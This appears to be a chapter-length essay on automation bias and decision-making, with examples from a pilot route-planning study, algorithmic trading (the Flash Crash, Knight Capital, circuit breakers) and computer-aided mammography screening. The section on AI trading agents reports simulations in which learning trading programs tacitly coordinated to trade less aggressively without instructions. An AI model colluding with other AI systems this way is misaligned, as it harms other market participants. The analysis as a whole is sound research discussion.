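Smith and colleagues' summary of Case 3 says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The comparison is between four pilots and one. The researchers report no significance test, but applying the chi-square test they used elsewhere to all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.30. Differences at least this large would therefore occur about 30 per cent of the time if the versions had no effect on the choice. A result of four out of ten pilots is compatible with a true share from about 12 to 74 per cent.

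The researchers also made many comparisons, which increases the chance that some will look significant by accident. They report seven tests of route choice and exploration across their two accounts. A strict correction for seven tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. Only the difference in final routes in Case 1 (p < 0.004) meets that threshold. The differences in exploration in Case 1 (p < 0.01) and Case 3 (p < 0.022) don't, and neither does the choice of the southern route in Case 2 (p < 0.044).

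They also counted who looked at each of four kinds of information in each case. One of these 16 comparisons was significant, about as many as chance would produce. It was for the airways display in Case 1, which sketchers had to open to draw a route.

Another difficulty is that the cases came in a fixed order. The pilots in the automatic group saw two good suggestions before the poor one, and may have learned to trust the program. Pilots who saw the poor suggestion first might have been more suspicious of it. But real tools usually give good advice, so people who use them at work will have had much more time to learn that trust.

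The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that showing pilots a computed route drew them towards it and made their choices more alike, at least in Case 1. The evidence that an unrequested suggestion leads more pilots into a bad decision is weaker and comes from one case. The think-aloud records make the explanation plausible but can't show how often it would happen.

### The repeat with dispatchers

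Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draws on both groups, 57 people in all, and concludes that a suggestion made early in people's own evaluation of a problem can change how they assess the situation and the alternatives and, if it is poor, can strongly influence them to make a bad decision.

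The repeat with dispatchers extends the finding to people who plan routes for a living. But it used the same program and came from largely the same researchers, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear with other tools. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a related later experiment, compared recommendations with continuous hints for pilots who had to choose another airport. That task is too different for the experiment to count as a replication.

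Airlines now use tools that suggest routes without being asked. One called Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan, such as a small change of course that would save seven minutes. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of its suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. We can't tell from that rate whether they accepted the right ones, or whether they looked for other routes before answering.

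### What the researchers recommended

Layton and colleagues rejected the idea that designers should automate less to keep people involved, because one sketcher had found the poor eastern route without any suggestion and others had wasted fuel. They also thought the label "overreliance" was too shallow to guide designers, because it doesn't explain why a pilot overlooked the storm. They advised designers to work out what each display will lead people to look at in specific situations, and then to test it with users. In Case 1, they had themselves failed to foresee that sketchers would choose a wider detour.

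Several pilots planned the start of a flight using the forecast weather when they needed the current weather, apparently without noticing which map was on the screen. Others didn't know how to read the wind charts. The researchers therefore recommended that programs make the state of the display obvious and show less data, in a form that makes its importance clear.

Other recommendations would change what the computer proposes. It could dim every airway with more than light turbulence and leave the pilot to connect the rest. It could warn the pilot when a route came too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. A dispatcher and the crew could also review each other's plans.

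Layton and colleagues' most direct answer to Case 3 was to have the computer show the best route of each type, for example one north of the storm and one south. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They did not test this design, and they worried that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

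## Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program places buy and sell orders, often too fast for anyone to check them first. A flight dispatcher, by contrast, sees a suggested route before any aircraft flies it. Traders decide in advance which orders the program may place and learn afterwards which ones it placed.

The term covers three uses, which leave people with different decisions.

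| Use | What people decide | What the program works out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithms | What to buy or sell, and how much | When to trade, in what amounts and on which exchange |
| Automated market making | Which shares to quote prices for, and how much risk to take | The prices, which it revises constantly |
| Systems that choose trades | How much money to commit, and which data and methods to use | What to buy or sell, as well as when and how |

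A market maker offers to buy a share at one price, say $49.99, and to sell it at a slightly higher price, say $50.01. The difference, called the spread, is the market maker's pay for being available and a cost to everyone else. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, and many of them make markets this way.

### Splitting a large order

In a hypothetical example, a trader at a pension fund has to buy 100,000 shares of one company. If she orders them all at once, she will use up the cheapest offers and pay more for the rest. She could hire a broker to watch the price and buy a little at a time, without revealing how much is left to buy. An execution algorithm can do much the same by timing its purchases to the market's usual daily pattern of trading.

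| Part of the day | Usual share of the day's volume | Shares to buy | Average price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 40% | 40,000 | $50.00 |
| Midday | 20% | 20,000 | $50.20 |
| Early afternoon | 15% | 15,000 | $50.40 |
| Before the close | 25% | 25,000 | $50.10 |

The shares cost an average of $50.125. If trading follows its usual pattern, this is also the average price across the whole market, which the schedule is designed to match. Four equal purchases would have averaged $50.175 and cost $5,000 more. On a day when the price fell steadily, equal purchases would have cost less, because the schedule buys so much in the morning.

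To buy 100,000 shares, a broker who bought 500 at a time would make 200 purchases and decide each time when to buy and how much to pay. A trader using an algorithm would make perhaps five decisions for the same order, each affecting thousands of shares.

A trader who wants to buy 100,000 shares first has to choose an algorithm. The main alternative to one that follows a schedule is one that buys a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume. At 5 per cent, she gets all her shares if the market trades 2 million that day, but only 50,000 if it trades 1 million. If it trades 4 million, she has them all by the time 2 million have traded, regardless of why trading is so heavy.

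The trader also decides when to start and stop the algorithm, and she sets caps on the price and on her share of the volume. Suppose she caps the price at $50.30 and the market stays above that all through the early afternoon. The algorithm skips the 15,000 shares it would have bought then. If she lets it catch up, it buys them before the close at $50.10, which saves $4,500 compared with buying them in the early afternoon. If the price had kept rising, she would have had to raise the cap and pay more, or go without the shares.

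### What the specialists decided

For most of the New York Stock Exchange's history, a specialist ran the auction for each stock from a post on the trading floor. The specialist set the opening price, quoted prices during the day and matched buyers with sellers. When an order came in, the specialist could ask nearby brokers for a better price. If nobody wanted to buy, the specialist could buy for their firm's own account. Some specialists abused this position, and in 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their customers.

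The exchange took over these tasks in steps. Until early 2003, specialists published the best available prices by hand. Then a program began to update them whenever the list of waiting orders changed, so trading algorithms could react to fresh prices. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Terrence Hendershott and two colleagues, used this change to estimate the algorithms' effect. Spreads narrowed, especially for large companies' shares.

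The exchange introduced the Hybrid Market in late 2006 and early 2007, automating many more of the trades themselves. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that the time needed to carry out an order at the market price fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Prices became less noisy, but spreads widened.

Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spreads to adverse selection, the risk of trading with somebody who knows more. A market maker who offers shares at $50.01 loses money if the buyer has just read news that makes them worth $50.50. A specialist with ten seconds to look at the order might have suspected that the buyer had news, but with less than one second, market makers have to protect themselves by charging everybody a little more.

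Automation reduced the cost of trading at this exchange in 2003 and raised it in 2006. This may be because the earlier change automated information, which helped everyone decide, while the later one automated execution and removed a point at which someone could still decide. But the two changes came at different times and differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

When the price of a share moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange paused automatic trading in it, and traders on the floor took over. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) studied the exchange's automation from 2003 to 2012 and argue that a design that preserves the relationships between traders makes a market more resilient. However, other exchanges kept trading the same share during a pause, so the pause could also send orders to places with even fewer buyers.

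### Two months without a floor

On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 while electronic trading continued. This gave researchers an unusual chance to test what floor traders still contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE shares with similar ones on Nasdaq, which has no floor. The comparison helps separate the effect of the closure from the turmoil across the whole market that month.

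Spreads and pricing errors rose for the NYSE shares relative to the others. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6 per cent. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine. After comparing two partial reopenings, Brogaard and colleagues concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

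Brokers still had telephones and trading software at home, so the closure tested the value of being on the trading floor, not the value of human judgment as such. The university's claim in its press release that humans are "still the best stock traders" therefore goes too far.

*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) examines the closing auction over the same two months and finds that it had improved. This auction sets the day's final price and accounts for more than a tenth of all trading. Most investors must submit orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers can enter, change or cancel theirs until ten seconds before the 4:00 close. The exchange also leaves the brokers' orders out of its public forecasts until 3:55.

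While the floor was closed, nobody could use these late orders. The volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final total, and the forecast price at that time was about 31 per cent closer to the final price. Both changes disappeared when the floor reopened on 26 May.

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Hu and Murphy's result shows that one group's freedom to decide can make other people's decisions worse. Floor brokers' clients can respond to news in the last ten minutes, while everyone else has to commit earlier, knowing less about what the price will be. The exchange charges more for the late orders, and Hu and Murphy estimate that this brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018.

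The NYSE and Nasdaq both published figures that favoured their own designs. The NYSE's figures showed that floor traders reduced volatility, though Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* notes that the exchange hadn't lost significant market share without them. Nasdaq's figures, in Markets Media, showed that its advantage in spreads grew as the market became more stressed.

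Floor brokers used to enter the late orders manually. Since 29 August 2025, they have used only software that automates the task, according to Lichoulas (2025) in *NYSE Closing Auction*.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length.

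At 2:32 pm, when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used an execution algorithm set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

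According to the official report, the same company had earlier sold as many contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand and with attention to price and time. The sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes. During the earlier sale, people could slow down when buyers became scarce, wait for an hour, or leave the rest for the next day. The 9 per cent rule settled these choices in advance, so the selling always continued.

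High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts around. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + k × s) in the next. Its sales settle at

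s = 900 / (1 − 0.09k)

The algorithm sells about 990 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times or more, sales never stabilize and grow every minute until the order is complete.

This model is much simpler than the real market, but something similar happened there. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the E-mini's price fell by 5.1 per cent. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

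By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon afterwards, and over the next 23 minutes the contract gained 6.4 per cent.

Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops below a certain level. These investors too had decided in advance, without specifying the lowest price they would accept.

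The algorithm's share of the blame is disputed, since by design it accounted for only about a tenth of the trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by filling the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could. In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

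### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened there on 1 August 2012.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed a new version on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused the signal that had once activated this function. Knight had also moved the code that signaled to the old function that an order was complete, so once activated, the function would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

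Before the market opened, Knight received 212 small orders that went to the old function. Once trading began, the function repeatedly sent new orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, half of them bets that prices would fall, and lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, a group of employees had received 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function. These could have served as a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

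Senior staff noticed the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen fell behind when volume was high, and it showed the positions but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits by heart. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new version from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse by activating the old function on those servers as well.

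Knight's staff had the authority to stop the program, but it traded so fast that each minute they spent diagnosing the fault cost an average of about $10 million. Like the first 737 MAX crews, they didn't know what they were overriding. They could have disconnected the program from the market without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Pauses, limits and kill switches

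Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of 1987, but on 6 May 2010 the market didn't fall quite far enough to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. Individual shares have their own limits and five-minute pauses.

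Fifteen minutes is long enough for the pension fund's trader to read the news and decide whether to continue buying, but the E-mini pause lasts only five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues still recommend short pauses because, if trading restarts with an auction, firms have to submit orders together and gain nothing by racing each other. This can calm a market even when the pause is too short for anyone to think.

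Fear of a circuit breaker can also lead people to sell before it closes the market. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it ended trading early on two of the first four days.

Pre-trade risk checks examine every order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC has required them since 2011, under a rule it adopted after the Flash Crash. A broker's computers must block orders that look like mistakes or duplicates, or that would take a customer or the broker over a set limit. Knight, the first firm penalised under the rule, paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). These checks work like Airbus's hard limits, because the firm decides in advance how much it may lose and doesn't have to decide again while its computers are making 1,500 trades a second.

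A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. It lets someone override the system with a single decision, without diagnosing the problem, but that decision is still unpleasant because it abandons customers' orders and leaves the firm with whatever it holds, possibly over a false alarm. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* therefore includes, among the controls that other brokers should consider, an automatic version that halts a system when it behaves abnormally. With this control, people decide in advance what counts as abnormal.

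### Who gained choices and who lost them

Supporters of automated markets say that investors gained choices while traders lost them, and the claim about investors is largely true. Cheaper trading makes more strategies worthwhile, just as spreadsheets made more prices worth testing. An investor who expects to earn 0.1 per cent by buying and reselling a share would expect to lose money if the two trades cost 0.2 per cent, but may well try it if they cost 0.02 per cent. Since 2019, the largest US online brokers have also charged no commission on ordinary share trades, partly because automated market makers pay them for their customers' orders.

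But the gains are uneven. Under the Hybrid Market, investors could trade faster but paid wider spreads. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders impose a cost on anyone too slow to react to a coming price change, including traditional market makers.

Floor traders certainly lost decisions, and the people who now supervise algorithms get less practice at trading by hand, but other people gained decisions. In a 2024 thesis, Culley describes how compliance officers, risk analysts and developers have become essential to how firms use trading algorithms, while senior managers several layers above struggle to influence how the firm behaves. The technician who missed the eighth server affected Knight's trading that day more than any of its traders did, and the programmer who writes a default price cap may affect thousands of orders without seeing any of them.

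### AI trading agents

Similar behaviour is riskier in a market than in most other places because every sale needs a buyer. In August 2007, several hedge funds that relied on computer models lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT concluded that at least one fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry. This hurt the others because their models had led them to own much the same shares.

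People had built those models and could read their rules. In the speech *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel*, CFTC commissioner Johnson (2024) cites international regulators who expect a deeper change from tools that can extend their own abilities without explicit human instruction. Several 2025 experiments tested whether such tools end up acting alike.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let programs learn to trade by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. In some markets, each program learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation. In markets with noisier prices, the programs stopped using aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. Because they all learned in the same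 way, they all became too cautious, and no program undercut the rest.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a classic experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier participants did. The models relied more on their own hints than people do, and so followed the crowd less. But when the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when that was the best strategy.

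Alejandro Lopez-Lira of the University of Florida found that language models in a simulated stock market followed the strategy in their instructions, whether or not it made money. That leaves the choice of strategy to whoever writes the instructions. It also means that many investors with similar instructions could trade in the same direction.

In October 2025, the startup Nof1 ran a public test with real money, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks with the same data and instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60 per cent, so they clearly didn't make the same trades. A single short contest with borrowed money is weak evidence of which model trades better. It also compared different models, so it doesn't show whether the thousands of customers who might use the same model would make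 similar trades.

The models in these experiments are old, and their successors are much more capable. Better models could be more alike if they all find the same profitable trade, or less alike if their owners give them different information and goals.

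## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening programmes X-ray healthy women every one to three years to find cancers before they cause symptoms. An examination usually produces four images, two of each breast. A radiologist looks for lumps, distortions and tiny white specks of calcium, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer.

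Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Unlike execution algorithms, which took over most of the small decisions in a large trade, CAD originally left all of radiologists' existing decisions to them and added thousands of new ones.

### The approved reading sequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the software's marks. They then look again with the marks displayed and decide whether any marked spot needs further tests. Radiologists must not drop their own finding because the software left it unmarked.

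If everyone follows this sequence, the marks can add recalls but can't remove any, so the software shouldn't cause anyone to miss a cancer. It was meant to catch oversights, which are fairly common. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) cites reviews in which 16 to 27 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings had left some visible sign on the earlier images.

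In 2001 radiologists used the software for less than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

### Nearly every mark was false

Gilbert and colleagues used a later version of ImageChecker, set to place an average of 2.5 false marks on each examination, 1.5 for lumps and 1 for calcium specks. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and five have cancer, which is close to the US rate. The radiologist finds four of the five cancers unaided, and the software marks each of the five in both images that show it.

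| Marks on 1,000 examinations | Number |
|---|---|
| False marks | 2,500 |
| Marks on the four cancers the radiologist has already found | 8 |
| Marks on the cancer the radiologist missed | 2 |

More than 99 per cent of the software's marks are false, and only two in 2,510 point to a cancer the radiologist missed. Even these figures overstate the software's performance, because in practice it fails to mark some cancers.

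The radiologists in Gilbert and colleagues' study normally read more than 5,000 examinations a year. At 2.5 false marks per examination, they would have to dismiss more than 12,500 marks a year. Each dismissal is a decision, though it may take only a second or two. The radiologist still has the same two options for each woman, to recall her or not.

An early study in a working clinic made computer-aided detection look worthwhile. Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey read 12,860 women's mammograms, first without the computer's marks and then with them. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they rejected 97.4 per cent of the marks, but the number of cancers found rose by 19.5 per cent, from 41 to 49. The recall rate rose from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

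A radiologist who knows that the software will check the images may read them less carefully the first time. A study would then credit the software with cancers that the radiologist would have found alone. To avoid this, researchers have to compare examinations read with the software to others read entirely without it.

### What happened in American clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published such a comparison in 2007. They collected 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time.

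| Per 1,000 mammograms at the seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Only the increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, and some cases never become dangerous. The software was good at marking calcium specks, which often accompany these cells, so it may have shifted attention towards the less dangerous disease. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Freer and Ulissey's study had roughly one-eighth as many recalls per additional cancer.

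The radiologist Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

In 2011 Fenton's group published a larger study of more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that radiologists who used the software recalled more healthy women but detected about the same share of invasive cancers. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* quotes the researchers' concern that the software "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality".

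### The radiologists' objections

Many radiologists rejected these findings. Yee collected their arguments in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. In the 2007 study, only 7 per cent of the mammograms were read with the software, and different radiologists read those with and without it. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, said the 2011 study's biggest problem was its old data, which ended in 2006. The trade magazine Health Imaging had reported a similar objection to the 2007 study, that the technology had since improved.

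Matthew Gromet, who headed breast imaging at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, answered Fenton with a review of 231,221 mammograms. He found that the software helped radiologists detect more of the cancers, with only a small rise in recalls. But his data came from one practice, whose radiologists may have used the software better than most.

A 2015 study by Constance Lehman and colleagues dealt with most of the objections. It covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of them with the software and 129,807 without it. They detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate of false alarms was also nearly the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience didn't explain the lack of benefit.

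Lehman's group also studied 107 radiologists who had each read some mammograms with the software and some without. They detected 83.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 89.6 per cent without it. The researchers advised caution about this result, since it came from a subgroup, and clinics may have used the software more often for difficult cases.

One unresolved objection was that these studies may have measured the effects of misuse as well as those of the approved sequence. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images, and clinic records don't show which came first. Even so, the studies measured patients' outcomes in actual practice.

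In a reading experiment with digital mammograms, Elodia Cole and colleagues found that the software had no significant effect on radiologists' performance and didn't change their diagnostic decisions (Yee, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*). Recalls had risen in Fenton's data but not in Lehman's, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss the software's marks. If so, they were making thousands of extra decisions a year that almost never changed the outcome. Lehman's group estimated that the software cost US healthcare more than $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying separately for it in 2017.

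### Following a mark and trusting a blank

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, or to dismiss a real cancer because the software left it unmarked.

Gilbert and colleagues looked for links between the software's marks and the decisions of eight British readers who re-read mammograms from 1996. The researchers already knew which women had later developed cancer.

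| Examination | Share recalled |
|---|---|
| No cancer, at least one mark | 7% |
| No cancer, no marks | 2% |
| Cancer, with a mark on it | 82% |
| Cancer, without a mark on it | 15% |

The marks may not have caused these differences. Software and radiologists look for the same signs, so they would often agree even if the radiologists never saw the marks. Also, many of the unmarked cancers were not found until years later and may have been invisible in 1996.

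Stronger evidence for the first direction comes from an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 examinations with and without the software. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that their recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9 to 23.9 per cent with the software. They also identified cancer in 42.1 per cent of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2 per cent. All 19 recalled more women, so the marks may have worked partly by making them more cautious.

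*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested the second direction. The researchers chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many that the software had got wrong. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it. The table shows how often each group recalled the women with cancer.

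| Cancers | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 in examinations with no marks | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software were less than half as likely as those without it to recall a woman whose cancer the software had left unmarked. After the experiment, six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without those six cancers, the recall rates for women with unmarked cancers were 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it, still a significant difference.

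But Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain a nine-point difference, like the one for correctly marked cancers, but probably not a 25-point difference.

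Readers were supposed to look at the images before the marks, which should have protected them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that it may not have, either because readers searched less thoroughly when there were no marks, or because they noticed something ambiguous, saw that the software had not marked it, and reinterpreted it as harmless. The software marked the images of so many healthy women that an examination without marks could seem more informative than one with them.

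The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers. In the new experiment it missed 20 of 30 cancers, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful this time because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category, supposedly from an AI system. They made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Both groups saw the suggestion before they had made up their own minds, unlike in the FDA's sequence.

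### The best readers and the hardest cancers

An average effect of zero can hide a gain for some people and a loss for others. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without ImageChecker, and the researchers found no significant overall effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them without the software, and the readers by how well they had told cancers from healthy cases.

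With the software, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers' rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones. The absence of a mark was therefore fairly good evidence against cancers that a radiologist would probably notice anyway, but poor evidence against the harder ones that get missed.

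Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also selected the six best readers by their scores without the software. Luck probably raised some of those scores, so the same readers might have done worse the second time with or without the software. The researchers considered this and thought it had little influence, but six readers are too few to be sure.

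### AI that decides how many people look

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every examination separately and discuss it if they disagree. Newer AI systems can change this arrangement because they rate the whole examination instead of just marking spots.

The largest randomised test so far is the Swedish MASAI trial. Its software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious spots in high-scoring examinations. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

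Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for up to two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Sweden invites most women to screening every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The table also includes the trial's previously published workload and detection figures.

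| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that radiologists with AI support did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, without a higher rate of false positives. It also credits AI with a 12 per cent reduction in cancers diagnosed in the following years. That claim is too strong, because Gommers and colleagues' estimate for these interval cancers is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. They had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they did.

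Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later or not at all. Earlier treatment may benefit women whose cancers would have surfaced later, but those whose cancers would never have troubled them get unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The next screening round can help distinguish the two groups, because if AI screening is finding cancers earlier, there should be fewer to find next time.

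Women in the AI group were probably at least as well off as the others, and those with a dangerous cancer that AI helped to find were better off. No one could show as much benefit from the older software. The trial was too short to show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

### The second opinions that disappeared

The radiologists made about 48,000 fewer readings with AI, and nearly all of these would have been second opinions. Two radiologists who read the same images separately sometimes disagree, and the programme then has the images looked at again. When only one radiologist reads an examination, nobody finds out whether a colleague would have recalled the woman. Of the five measures, the decision count fell by almost half, and the spread of choices for a single examination could no longer be observed.

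Under the old rule, every woman got a second reader. In MASAI, the researchers set a cut-off between risk scores of 9 and 10 and the software applied it to each woman, so the radiologist reading her examination had no say in whether she got a second reader. A cut-off one point lower would have given more women two readers and saved less reading work.

The remaining reader also knows the score. Alberdi and colleagues' experiment gives reason to worry that a low score could lead radiologists to miss cancers. This may have happened in individual cases, but the AI group's results show that it didn't outweigh the benefits overall.

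Radiologists may spend some of the saved time on other decisions. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said that radiologists could focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. Gorry and Scott Morton made a similar prediction for managers in 1971. The trial did not require hospitals to use the time that way, and they could instead employ fewer radiologists.

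### A rarer alarm in Germany

The PRAIM study, published in 2025, tested a different arrangement in the German screening programme, where two readers still examined every mammogram. It included 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

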